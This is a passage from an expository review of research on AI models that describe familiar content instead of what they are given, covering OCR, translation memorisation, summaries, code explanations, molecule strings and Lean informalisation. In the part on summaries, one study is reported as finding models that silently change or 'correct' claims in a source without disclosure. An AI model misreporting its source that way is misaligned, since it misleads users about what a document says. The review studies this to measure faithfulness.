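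In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional text recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts, which scholars need copied exactly as printed. They used 90 scanned Greek pages and about 3,200 scanned lines of Arabic. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, was the most accurate overall, although one vision-language model matched it on Greek characters. Tesseract, which lacked such training, did worse than most of the vision-language models.

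The kinds of error differed more clearly than the totals. When a vision-language model misread an Arabic word, it produced another real word 45% of the time, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract. For Greek, the figures were 27%, 17% and 21%. A proofreader is more likely to miss an error that is a real word.

Karamolegkou and colleagues then rendered altered texts as new page images. Rearranging whole words had little effect, raising the character error rate of the vision-language models by at most 1.7 points. Rearranging letters had a large one. In the most severe version, which redistributed all the letters in a sentence among its words, the error rate rose by these amounts:

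| Rise in character error rate (points) | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional recognisers | 2.8–6.1 | 2.5–5.7 |
| Vision-language models | 12.6–42.5 | 10.6–26.2 |

Performance fell more for every vision-language model than for either traditional recogniser, in both languages. The models may have been correcting the text into real words, but Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the models may also be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. In the most severe version, the second explanation seems at least as likely, since hardly any original words are left to recover.

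To separate guessing from misreading, they measured how much the image contributed to each token t that a model wrote:

$$\text{gain}(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid I, q)}{P(t \mid q)},$$

where I is the image of the page and q is the prompt. A low gain means that the model would probably have written the same token without seeing the page. On the real Greek scans, olmOCR's whole-word errors had a lower gain than its small misreadings, as one would expect if it had guessed the words. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. Two models can therefore make the same plausible mistake for different reasons, and a wrong word that looks like a guess may still have depended on the image.

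One attempted remedy, a method called M3ID, uses the same comparison. It computes the next token's probability with and without the image, then shifts the result away from what the model would write without it. In noisy-channel terms, it discounts the prior. M3ID lowered the character error rate of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points on Greek, but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points on Arabic.

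### Translating a text the model remembers

A translator can render a sentence well in many ways, so researchers usually score machine translations against a human one, called the *reference*. BLEU, a common measure, counts shared wording. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4},$$

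where BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. COMET measures closeness in meaning instead. It is a neural network that was trained on human quality ratings and compares a translation with both the source and the reference.

Comparing a translation's COMET and BLEU scores can reveal memorisation. A good translation should have a high COMET score but a moderate BLEU score, because an independent translator rarely chooses the same words in the same order as the reference. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a COMET score of 0.9 with a BLEU score of 40 as a sign of skill, and the same COMET score with a BLEU score of 80 as a sign that the model has already seen the reference.

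Researchers tested Bloomz, a model known to have been trained on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages. As a control, they used Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reported training on FLORES. Bloomz scored 87.6 BLEU when translating 997 FLORES sentences from English into Tamil, but only 0.1 and 0.8 on two other English–Tamil collections. It could hardly translate into Tamil and had evidently memorised the FLORES translations.

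Tan and colleagues then changed the source to see whether Bloomz would still produce the memorised Tamil. In one test, Llama paraphrased each source sentence. In another, it translated the sentence's Portuguese counterpart into the source language. With Vietnamese as the source language, Bloomz scored 62 BLEU on the paraphrases and 79 on the translations from Portuguese. The translations shared much less wording with the original Vietnamese than the paraphrases did, so overlap with the memorised source does not fully explain what triggers recall.

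If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the memorised translation is still faithful to it, and no substitution has taken place. The cases where Llama garbled the source are more telling. For example, it turned an Assamese sentence into a Chinese one about "Tea and Tea Four Leaves" keeping a safe distance from telepaths. The original was about two astronauts, Chiao and Sharipov, keeping a safe distance from a spacecraft's thrusters. Bloomz still scored 45–50 BLEU when it translated Chinese sources of this kind into Tamil. In some other languages, Llama's versions shared almost no wording with the originals, yet Bloomz scored 20–60. For many of these sentences, Bloomz must have produced something close to the memorised translation of the original, which it had not been given.

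The garbled sentences often kept names and numbers, so Tan and colleagues suspected that these act as triggers. They replaced the names, dates and quantities in about 640 sentences. For instance, they changed a footballer's nationality from Brazilian to Argentine, or his number of matches from 53 to 78. Replacing one item lowered Bloomz's BLEU score by 5–10 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10–20.

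These drops overstate the loss of recall. Each translation was still scored against the original reference, so a translator who faithfully wrote "Argentine" would lose points for not writing "Brazilian". Llama's scores also fell, by about 5 points when one item was changed and 10 when all of them were. At most half of Bloomz's largest drop therefore seems to reflect weaker recall, and less if its higher starting scores left more room to fall. BLEU also doesn't measure how often Bloomz wrote "Brazilian" when its source had "Argentine". Counting the translations that contained the old name and those that contained the new one would have measured substitution directly.

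Memorising sentences in some language pairs can affect translation in others. Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES sentences, always translating to or from English, until it had memorised many of them. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points for most language pairs it had never trained on, which alone would suggest that it had improved, but its COMET scores fell for nearly all pairs. The researchers suggest that it recited some sentences and translated the rest worse than before.

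### Galen with and without a published translation

Bloomz is a small model with known training data. For commercial models, whose training data is mostly secret, researchers can instead compare texts that have a published translation with texts that do not. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, using two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. *On Mixtures*, a theoretical treatise, has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a book of recipes, had never been published in English.

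GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated ten passages from each work. Specialists marked the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced them. Each translation started with 100 points and lost 1 point for every minor error per 100 words, 5 for every major error and 25 for every critical error. The average score was 95.2 for *On Mixtures* and 79.9 for the drug book.

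The models' memory of the published translations could explain this gap. One result supports this: without the three hardest passages of the drug book, the specialists' scores for the two works differed by only 2.1 points, but the drug book's BLEU score was still 47% lower. The models translated the two works about equally well, but their wording was much closer to the reference for the work with published translations.

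The rest of the evidence points the other way, or at least weakens the case:

- Against either published translation alone, BLEU scores for *On Mixtures* ranged from 13 to 36. Zainaldin and colleagues would expect more than 50 from a model reciting a translation word for word.
- The critical errors in the drug book were concentrated in two passages full of rare terms, mostly names of minerals and plants. Across its ten passages, the share of rare words had a correlation of −0.97 with quality. Without those two passages, the correlation was −0.71 and just short of statistical significance.
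- *On Mixtures* had two reference translations and the drug book only one. BLEU gives credit for matching either reference, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

Rare vocabulary is a convincing explanation for the two failed passages, but it does not explain why the BLEU gap persisted in the easier ones. The scoring and partial memorisation remain plausible causes of that gap. Zainaldin and colleagues likewise conclude that memorisation probably plays some role.

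Even if a model had recalled a published translation perfectly, that would not have been a substitution, because the published translations are of the same text the models received. To find substitutions, the researchers would have had to alter the Greek, for example by replacing one of the four qualities in *On Mixtures* with another, and check whether the English changed to match. The automatic scores might not have helped. COMET gave 73 out of 100 to a passage translated by ChatGPT that the specialists had given 0, only slightly below the average of 77 for the passages that had gone well.

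### Summarising altered documents

A summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing detail is weak evidence that the model did not read it. A summary can also exaggerate the findings of the source it was given without drawing on a familiar version. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that summaries by 6 of 10 models were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain generalised conclusions. Most often, the summary turned a statement about some quantity of cases into one about the whole group. The tendency was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, while summaries by the Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the originals.

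An altered-source test would separate the two problems by changing one finding in a well-known paper and checking whether the summary gives the original or the altered finding. Three studies from 2026 use similar designs, but none isolates substitution.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in a source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of primary schools performing well to "nearly two thirds". It then uses a language model to compute how much less probable an existing summary is given the altered source. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a small drop suggests that it omits it. The method does not ask a model to summarise the altered source, so it cannot show whether the model would restore "three quarters".

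*MemoReason* (2026) replaces real names and other entities in documents with fictitious ones, then asks models questions that require reasoning about the text. Accuracy fell significantly when all the entities were fictitious. The results suggest that mixing real and fictitious entities adds a further difficulty, since accuracy partly recovered once more than half of the entities had been replaced. The paper attributes this to conflicts between the document's claims and what the models remember about the remaining real entities. The test did not cover summaries, but if the same holds for them, a document that closely resembles a known one may be riskier to summarise than a wholly unfamiliar one.

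*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) comes closest to this topic. It tests how models summarise documents that contain a planted claim, which may be deliberately false. It attributes undisclosed departures from the document to alignment training, a part of post-training. An annotator reads the document, the claim and the summary, and decides whether the summary kept the claim or changed, weakened, corrected or avoided it. Leaving out side details, such as the number of researchers, does not count against a summary.

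These labels separate omission from correction, which most tests of summaries do not, but they still combine different outcomes. A summary that reports the false claim and then openly disputes it would not count as faithful, because that label rules out corrections, even though its reader learns what the document says. A planted falsehood also conflicts with a model's general knowledge, but may not conflict with any particular document it has memorised. A model that corrects the claim may be applying that general knowledge, or following its training to avoid spreading misinformation, without having mistaken the document for another one.

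## Explaining computer programs and chemical structures in words

Programs are better than documents for altered-source tests because a program's text determines its behaviour. A researcher can change one line, run the program to confirm that it now does something different, and know what a faithful explanation must describe.

### Changing one line of a program

Programmers sometimes check how good their tests are by planting small faults, called *mutations*, in working code and seeing whether the tests catch them. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) used mutations to check whether a model's explanation reflects the code it was given.

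Researchers gave a model a Python program and asked it to explain the code in plain English. They then changed one behaviour of the program and made the same request in a new session, so that the model could not compare the two versions. They turned off random sampling to keep the model's wording as consistent as possible. A person then tried to identify the change by reading the two explanations.

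The researchers made three kinds of change. Statement changes remove, repeat or reorder lines. Value changes alter a number or another parameter. Decision changes alter an operator, such as turning "greater than" into "less than".

One of the programs stores numbers in a *heap*, a list that keeps its smallest number at the front. Its function `get_min` returns `heap[0]`, the first element. The altered version returns `heap[-1]`, the last element in Python. GPT-4 explained both versions as returning the smallest element. For the altered version this is a substitution, because the last number in a heap can be the smallest only if the heap has one number or contains duplicates.

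GPT-4 did identify some changes to well-known algorithms. Merge sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it in half. When the altered code divided the length by 3 instead of 2 to find the splitting point, GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and gave the correct number. But when the same function contained the condition `len(arr) < 1` instead of `len(arr) > 1`, GPT-4 still wrote that the code checks whether the length is greater than 1.

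Khatib and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on 324 changes to 12 programs that GPT-4 had largely written. People could identify the change in 76.5% of cases when the program was a single function. The figure fell to 33.3% for programs with one class (a bundle of data and the functions that use it), 28.4% for those with several classes, and 17.3% for those that also ran several threads at once. Two raters independently classified every case and agreed on 96.6% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93. Neither the kind of change nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference.

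The second test used 50 human-written programs from a collection called Less Basic Python Problems, with one change of each kind per program. It compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.2:

| Changes identified (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement (50 changes) | 46.0 | 76.0 |
| Decision (50 changes) | 44.0 | 88.0 |
| Value (50 changes) | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| All 150 changes | 49.3 | 85.3 |

Most of these programs are single functions, so GPT-4's 49.3% is best compared with the 76.5% it scored on single functions in the first test. The earlier score may be higher because GPT-4 had helped write that code and could explain it more easily, or because the human-written problems are harder. The collection's creators tried to keep the problems out of training data, so GPT-4 is less likely to have recalled these particular programs, but it could still have recalled the standard algorithms they use.

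One rater classified the results of the second test. Any bias the rater had should have affected both models similarly, so the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is more certain than either model's score.

Of the changes it detected, GPT-5.2 also described more than 48% as errors, using words such as "bug" or "will crash". Such an answer can be a report with a correction. But Khatib and colleagues found that both models often mentioned a change and then described the program as if it still worked as intended. Since these cases counted as successes, some of the 85.3% may be only partly faithful.

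### Omissions among the missed changes

GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 changes, or 14.7%. The raters counted a change as missed whenever they could not identify it from the two explanations, which can happen through either omission or substitution, so this figure is not the model's substitution rate.

Both omission and substitution occurred in GPT-4's explanations of Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The algorithm uses a helper function, `find`, to look up which group a point belongs to. In one altered version, `find` returned nothing when it reached the answer. GPT-4's explanation omitted the return value and described only the search, so it fitted both the original and the altered code. Another version reversed the condition for stopping the search, and GPT-4 made a substitution by describing the original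 condition.

Khatib and colleagues describe these two types of failure but do not count them separately. Twelve of GPT-5.2's 22 misses were statement changes. Many of these could be omissions, because a summary can easily pass over a deleted line.

Omission may also explain much of GPT-4's decline on complex programs. The median length was 60 lines for programs whose changes were identified and 116 lines for programs whose changes were missed. Explanations of longer programs usually leave out more details, so even accurate explanations are less likely to mention the line that changed. The fall from 76.5% to 17.3% therefore does not show that GPT-4 substituted familiar code more often in longer programs.

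GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest, and GPT-5.2 was tested only on short programs. Khatib and colleagues expect GPT-5.2 to do worse on larger programs, but still better than GPT-4. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on one sample at each of the four complexity levels and saw the same types of failure. These results don't show how often current models describe different code from what they were given when they explain a large codebase.

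When comparing two programs, models can also recognise an algorithm without checking the details. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) asked models whether programs in different languages did the same thing. In one case, a model answered that both programs built their output in the same way, but did not check whether they gave the same output for the same input.

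### What names tell a model

The name `get_min` still describes the original code after the change, so GPT-4 may have relied on the name, on its knowledge of heaps, or on both. A printed label can have the same effect. One program printed each customer's balance after the label "Wallet: ". Khatib and colleagues changed it to print the contents of the customer's shopping cart but kept the label, and GPT-4 still wrote that the program printed wallet balances.

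Programmers can usually rename a function or variable throughout a program without changing what the program does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) used this to test how much models depend on names. They replaced the names in programs with uninformative ones and had four models summarise both versions. GPT-4o then scored each summary from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference summary.

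The effect of removing names depended on the type of program. ClassEval consists of classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long. Without those names, GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the other three models lost 11 to 20 points. LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to programming-contest problems, where names are often single letters. No model lost more than 6 points on it, and Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly higher without the names.

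One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game. Changing the names made little difference to models' summaries of a short contest program that turns a string into a palindrome, because its purpose is clear from what it does to the characters.

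The lower scores do not mean the summaries became less faithful. A line-by-line account of Minesweeper can be entirely correct and still score badly because it omits the purpose given in the reference summary. Such an account may even be safer for someone checking the program for faults, because it has to follow the code, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know what the program is for.

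Names may also help models recall particular programs. In a separate test, Le and colleagues gave programs new inputs that changed their outputs, asked models to predict the new outputs, and counted how often a model gave the old output instead. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names made of look-alike characters, and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These numbers are small, and the other two models showed little or no such effect. Still, the old outputs are hard to explain unless the models remembered the programs, and the drop when the names changed suggests that familiar names help trigger that memory.

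### Names that contradict the code

Names that point to the wrong behaviour provide a stronger test of whether names cause substitutions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a natural example found with CHIVE, an automated system that searches for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user prompts. When CHIVE finds such behaviour, an AI agent edits the prompt and collects new responses to see which edits make the behaviour disappear.

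In this example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`.

`Math.random()` returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore generates a whole number from 0 to 9, then adds 2 to give a result from 2 to 11.

Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. That would be correct for the usual way of choosing a random number between two limits, which multiplies by `max - min`, but the script multiplies by `max`. Gemma's answer therefore describes the familiar version instead of the script's code.

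Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in just 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Since the calculation stayed the same, this is good evidence that the names caused the substitution. These results do not show how common such errors are, because CHIVE looks for unusual responses. Gemma also answered without extended reasoning, and might have worked through the arithmetic if it had been allowed to reason first.

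CHIVE also found a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a language for numerical computing. The model did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. It seems to have used a stock example it associates with MATLAB rather than another version of the user's program.

It is hard to find the cause of such errors from a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for interpreting activations, and none helped it predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. A user who suspects a name has misled a model can more easily change the name and ask again.

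Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, systematically tested misleading names by replacing the names in one function with those from an unrelated function. They showed models the renamed code with two descriptions, one for each function, and asked which matched the code. As a control, they used neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`.

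| Correct description chosen (%) | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

With placeholders, the last three models did almost as well as with the original names, so they could match the code to its description without help from names. With misleading names, they chose the description of the other function 21–27% of the time, so the names often outweighed the information in the code.

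When the models wrote their own summaries, misleading names made the wording more similar to the description of the other function, although it stayed closer to the description of the actual code. This result is harder to interpret because Shen and colleagues measured word overlap, and a summary that explained the code correctly but repeated its misleading names would also overlap more with the wrong description.

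Names had less influence when the answer was visible in nearby code. Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding lines determined the type. A misleading name changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Working out what a whole function does requires combining many lines, which may be why names have more influence there.

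Shen and colleagues also tried changing the prompt and training models further, but neither removed the effect of misleading names. The models in these experiments are now old. Le and colleagues included somewhat newer ones in their output-prediction test and told them to work through each program step by step. Misleading names lowered their accuracy by between 0.3 and 8.9 points, depending on the model and the collection of programs. The effect may be smaller because the models predicted outputs instead of explaining programs, because they reasoned step by step, or because they were better models.

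A model's confidence may not reveal that a name has misled it. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested reasoning models on code with misleading names. When the names distorted the code's apparent meaning only slightly, accuracy rose gradually with confidence in the middle range, from about 38% to 42%. When they distorted it more, accuracy peaked at about 55% and then fell to about 33% as confidence increased.

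Names can mislead people too, as Shen and colleagues point out. But they are good evidence of what the programmer intended, so a model should not ignore them altogether.

### Molecules written as strings

Chemists often give molecules to language models in a notation called SMILES, which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, and atoms written next to each other are bonded. The notation usually leaves out hydrogen atoms. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is `c1ccccc1`, where the lower-case letters show that the ring is aromatic, meaning that its bonding makes it especially stable.

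The string `CC(N)C(=O)O` represents the amino acid alanine. From left to right, it shows a carbon, a second carbon with a nitrogen attached, and a third carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another. A small change to such a string can make it represent a different substance. For example, `CC(=O)O` is acetic acid, while `CC(=O)[O-]` is acetate, its negatively charged form.

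The same molecule can have many SMILES strings, because a writer can start at any atom and follow the branches in any order. For example, starting at alanine's middle carbon can give `C(C(=O)O)(N)C`. Chemical software can apply fixed rules to produce a single *canonical* string for each molecule, or choose the order of the atoms at random to produce a *randomised* string.

Randomising a SMILES string changes the text but not the molecule, whereas mutating a program changes its meaning but leaves most of its text the same. Comparing a model's descriptions of the canonical and randomised strings can help to separate recall from parsing, which here means working out the structure from the string. A model that can parse SMILES reliably should do equally well with both, while one that remembers descriptions of known molecules should do better with the canonical string, which it is more likely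 to have seen in training.

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, made this comparison as part of ChemIQ, a set of 816 chemistry questions. The table gives results for three reasoning models with their largest reasoning budgets, where these could be set:

| Correct answers (%), canonical / randomised | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
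|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path between two marked atoms (54 molecules) | 88.9 / 55.6 | 72.2 / 53.7 | 66.7 / 51.9 |
| Systematic name (100 molecules) | 29 / 28 | 44 / 33 | 30 / 10 |
| Product of a reaction (45 reactions) | 55.6 / 64.4 | 62.2 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 37.8 |

The gap is large for the shortest-path question, which asks for the number of bonds between two marked positions. A shortcut that randomised strings remove is a more likely explanation than recall. The canonical strings for this question always begin at one of the marked positions, so a model can often work out the distance from where the other mark appears in the string.

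Naming a molecule is closer to restating a source, because a systematic name describes the molecule's structure in words. For example, alanine is "2-aminopropanoic acid" under the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that a separate program could convert back into the right structure.

On this task, o3-mini did about equally well with canonical and randomised strings. It named 16 molecules correctly from both, 13 only from the canonical string and 12 only from the randomised one. If it had relied heavily on remembered canonical strings, it should have named many more molecules only from the canonical string than only from the randomised one. DeepSeek-R1, however, named three times as many molecules from canonical strings as from randomised ones. Gemini's 11-point gap shrank to 1 point with a slightly smaller reasoning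 budget, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

Even a large gap in naming does not establish recall. Runcie and colleagues also built 30 artificial molecules by attaching six randomly chosen chemical groups to a benzene ring. Few of these are likely to have appeared in training data, yet o3-mini named 83% correctly from canonical strings and only 30% from randomised ones. The canonical order apparently made the structure easier to parse, perhaps because it kept each group together or followed patterns the model knew from other molecules. The difference was much smaller, and sometimes reversed, for simpler artificial molecules, which had only three halogen atoms attached to a ring or pair of rings.

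Ordinary parsing errors were also common. o3-mini correctly counted the carbon atoms in a molecule 92% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 70% at its lowest. GPT-4o, which does not use extended reasoning, was right 4% of the time. A model that miscounts atoms can easily describe the wrong molecule, even if it isn't substituting a familiar one.

The performance of newer models still depends on how a molecule is written. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with nine notations. For every model and measure of performance, they recorded which notation did best, counting a tie for each notation in it. MolJSON, which lists every atom and bond explicitly, was among the best 75 times, canonical SMILES 66 times and randomised SMILES 38 times. MolJSON's inventors introduced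 it only after the models' release, so the models cannot have memorised molecules in this notation. This suggests that an explicit structure can matter more than a familiar format.

Familiar notations did better when the task involved matching a molecule to a description in words. IUPAC names were among the best notations for all 16 models, canonical SMILES for 13, randomised SMILES for 7 and MolJSON for 3. This could be a sign of recall, but a simpler explanation for the IUPAC names is that they often share words with the descriptions.

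### Mistakes in descriptions of molecules

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MolErr2Fix*, studied full descriptions of molecules. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describe molecules from their SMILES strings. Chemists then marked the mistakes, explained them and wrote corrections. The resulting collection has 1,193 mistakes in descriptions of 525 molecules:

| Type of mistake | Share (%) |
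|---|---|
| Wrong chemical group or attachment | 26.6 |
| Wrong class of compound | 25.4 |
| Wrong parent compound or derivative | 18.4 |
| Wrong number of atoms or parts | 12.7 |
| Wrong three-dimensional arrangement | 9.3 |
| Wrong position in the molecule | 7.5 |

Wu and colleagues deliberately collected faulty descriptions, so the figures do not show how often models make mistakes or why they make them. A model that names the wrong parent compound may be describing a better-known relative of the molecule, or it may have misread one part of the string. The chemists classified the errors in each description but did not check whether it fitted another molecule. Comparing the faulty descriptions with descriptions of similar, better-known compounds would help identify cases where the model described one of those compounds instead.

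Models were also poor at finding and correcting these mistakes. Grok-3 was the best at detecting which types of mistake a description contained, with an F1 score of 66.6 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of real mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that are real.) Wu and colleagues also pointed out the faulty passage and asked for a correction. GPT-4o, used as the judge, found that no model's answers matched the chemists' version more than 12.5% of the time. Some valid corrections may have failed because they differed from the chemists' version, but the low scores suggest that asking one of these models to check a description offered little protection against mistakes.

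A more direct test for substitution would use the mutation study's approach and alter a well-known molecule, for example by moving one chlorine atom in a common drug. A description that still placed the chlorine in its original position would be a substitution, one that did not mention its position would be an omission, and one that put it in a third position would be an ordinary misreading. Giving the model the altered molecule as both a canonical and a randomised string would then show whether a familiar-looking string makes substitution more likely.

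## Putting formal mathematics into words

Like a program, a Lean statement has one exact meaning, so anyone who knows the language can work out what a faithful restatement must contain. Informalisation puts that meaning into ordinary language for people who don't know Lean. The following line shows what the task involves:

`∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, Continuous f → ∃ x, ∀ y, f y ≤ f x`

### Reading a Lean statement

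The first part, `∀ f : ℝ → ℝ`, means "for every function f that takes a real number and returns a real number". `Continuous f →` adds a *hypothesis*, a condition that f must meet, which here is roughly that its graph has no breaks. The conclusion, `∃ x, ∀ y, f y ≤ f x`, means that there is a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y. The full statement means that every continuous function on the whole real line has a maximum. This is false, because f(x) = x is continuous but has no largest value.

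A model has to keep `∃` ("there is") and `∀` ("for every") in the right order. If it swaps them in "there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x)", the statement becomes "for every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is true of any function, because x can equal y.

The model may also need information from outside the theorem's statement. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r, which matches the usual meaning, so "even" is a safe translation. But a project can define its own terms and give a familiar name to an unfamiliar concept. A file can also declare a hypothesis once, near the top, and leave it out of the statements of the theorems that depend on it.

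The false statement closely resembles the extreme value theorem, which most calculus courses teach. That theorem covers continuous functions on a closed bounded interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints.

| Rendering | Wording |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "Every continuous function from the real numbers to the real numbers has a maximum." |
| Incomplete | "A continuous function has a maximum." |
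| Substituted | "Every continuous real-valued function on a closed bounded interval has a maximum." |

The incomplete version doesn't specify where the function is defined, so it fits both statements, although many readers will assume the function is defined on the interval. The substituted version is also a silent repair because it turns a false claim into a true one.

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a mathematical claim stronger, whereas in most texts a missing detail makes a restatement vaguer. If a model drops the word "continuous" from the faithful version, the result is the claim that every function on the real line has a maximum.

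Several features of a Lean file can prompt a model to recall the familiar theorem. An author might name the statement `extreme_value_theorem` or describe the intended result in a comment. Lean ignores both when it checks a proof, just as Python ignores the meaning of a name like `get_min`. Even without a helpful name or comment, a statement that mentions a continuous function and a maximum may be enough.

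### The argument that informalisation is easier

Many researchers consider informalisation easier than formalisation. The 2025 survey *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* describes it as usually easier. *AIProver* gives the reason that a formal statement already contains every hypothesis, type and quantifier, so the writer only has to express what is there.

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on Isabelle, another formal language for mathematics. Codex translated 38 of 150 competition problems (25%) perfectly from English into Isabelle. It also translated 38 Isabelle theorems, lemmas and definitions into English, and the researchers judged 29 of the translations (76%) more or less correct.

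The two figures are hard to compare because the material and the standard both differed. For the English versions, Wu and colleagues assumed that readers would supply obvious context and correct mistakes whenever the intended meaning was clear. That is reasonable for an expert who wants the gist, but a reader who corrects an English version from general knowledge may end up with the familiar theorem even if the source states something else.

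More recent evidence comes from *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 143 results from recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write Lean versions of the theorems and proofs, and drafted English sketches of the proofs. Experts had to make substantive changes to 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 13% of the English sketches.

This supports the view that prose is easier to get right, but it isn't a clean test of informalisation. GPT-5.6 Sol had the original paper as well as the Lean proof when it wrote each sketch, and the experts checked the sketch against the paper's argument, so a sketch could pass if it followed the paper where the Lean proof differed. A sketch may also leave out routine steps, whereas a theorem statement must include every condition. The experts wrote the English theorem statements themselves, so the study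 provides no error rate for those.

### Errors despite a complete source

A model may not use all of the source it is given, even when that source is complete. Wu and colleagues published Codex's outputs without sorting its errors by cause, and some of the outputs mix the source with a textbook version.

The simplest example is the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which equals π²/6. Textbooks write its terms as 1/i² and start at i = 1. The Isabelle source starts at n = 0, so its terms are 1/(n + 1)². Codex kept the source's formula but started at n = 1, as a textbook would. This drops the first term, so the sum is too small by 1.

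Codex made a similar mistake with the mean value theorem, which states that at some point between a and b, a smooth curve's slope equals its average slope from a to b. The source requires the curve to have a slope at every point from a to b, including the endpoints. The usual textbook version requires a slope only between the endpoints, but adds that the curve must be continuous at the endpoints. Codex used the textbook's slope condition but left out continuity, which makes the theorem false. For example, a function that is 0 from 0 up to but not including 1, and jumps to 1 at 1, has an average slope of 1 over that interval, but its slope is 0 at every point between the endpoints. Codex also called the point where the slopes are equal c, as many textbooks do, although the source calls it x.

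Both results count as other errors, so a count of pure substitutions would miss some cases where familiar text probably influenced the answer.

Two of the other sources, one about connected spaces and the other about compact spaces, each state that a product of spaces has the property exactly when the product is empty or every space in it has the property. Codex translated the statement about connected spaces in full. For compact spaces, it gave only the direction known as Tychonoff's theorem, a famous result, and only for a finite list of spaces. The restatement was still true, so this is an omission, but Codex kept the part a student is most likely to have seen.

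The collection also includes one theorem twice, once under its name, `Casorati_Weierstrass`, and once without it. The theorem concerns a function f that is differentiable near a point z but not necessarily at z, and neither f nor 1/f approaches a limit at z. Without the name, Codex correctly described where f is differentiable and replaced the condition about limits with an equivalent one. With the name, it made f differentiable at z as well and, instead of the condition about limits, required only that f not be constant near z, which makes the theorem false. Codex may have departed from the source because of the name, but one pair can't establish this, and the false version doesn't match the textbook theorem either.

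Familiarity cannot explain all of Codex's errors. The central limit theorem describes how sums of many random quantities behave. Its best-known version requires the quantities to be independent and to have the same distribution. The source included both conditions, but Codex dropped the second. Recalling the textbook theorem would have prevented this mistake.

### How AIProver wrote and checked its English

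*AIProver* used informalisation on a much larger scale, to create English theorems and proofs for training and testing systems that translate into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote the English versions from about 18,800 Lean theorems and 40,000 theorems in Mizar, an older formal language.

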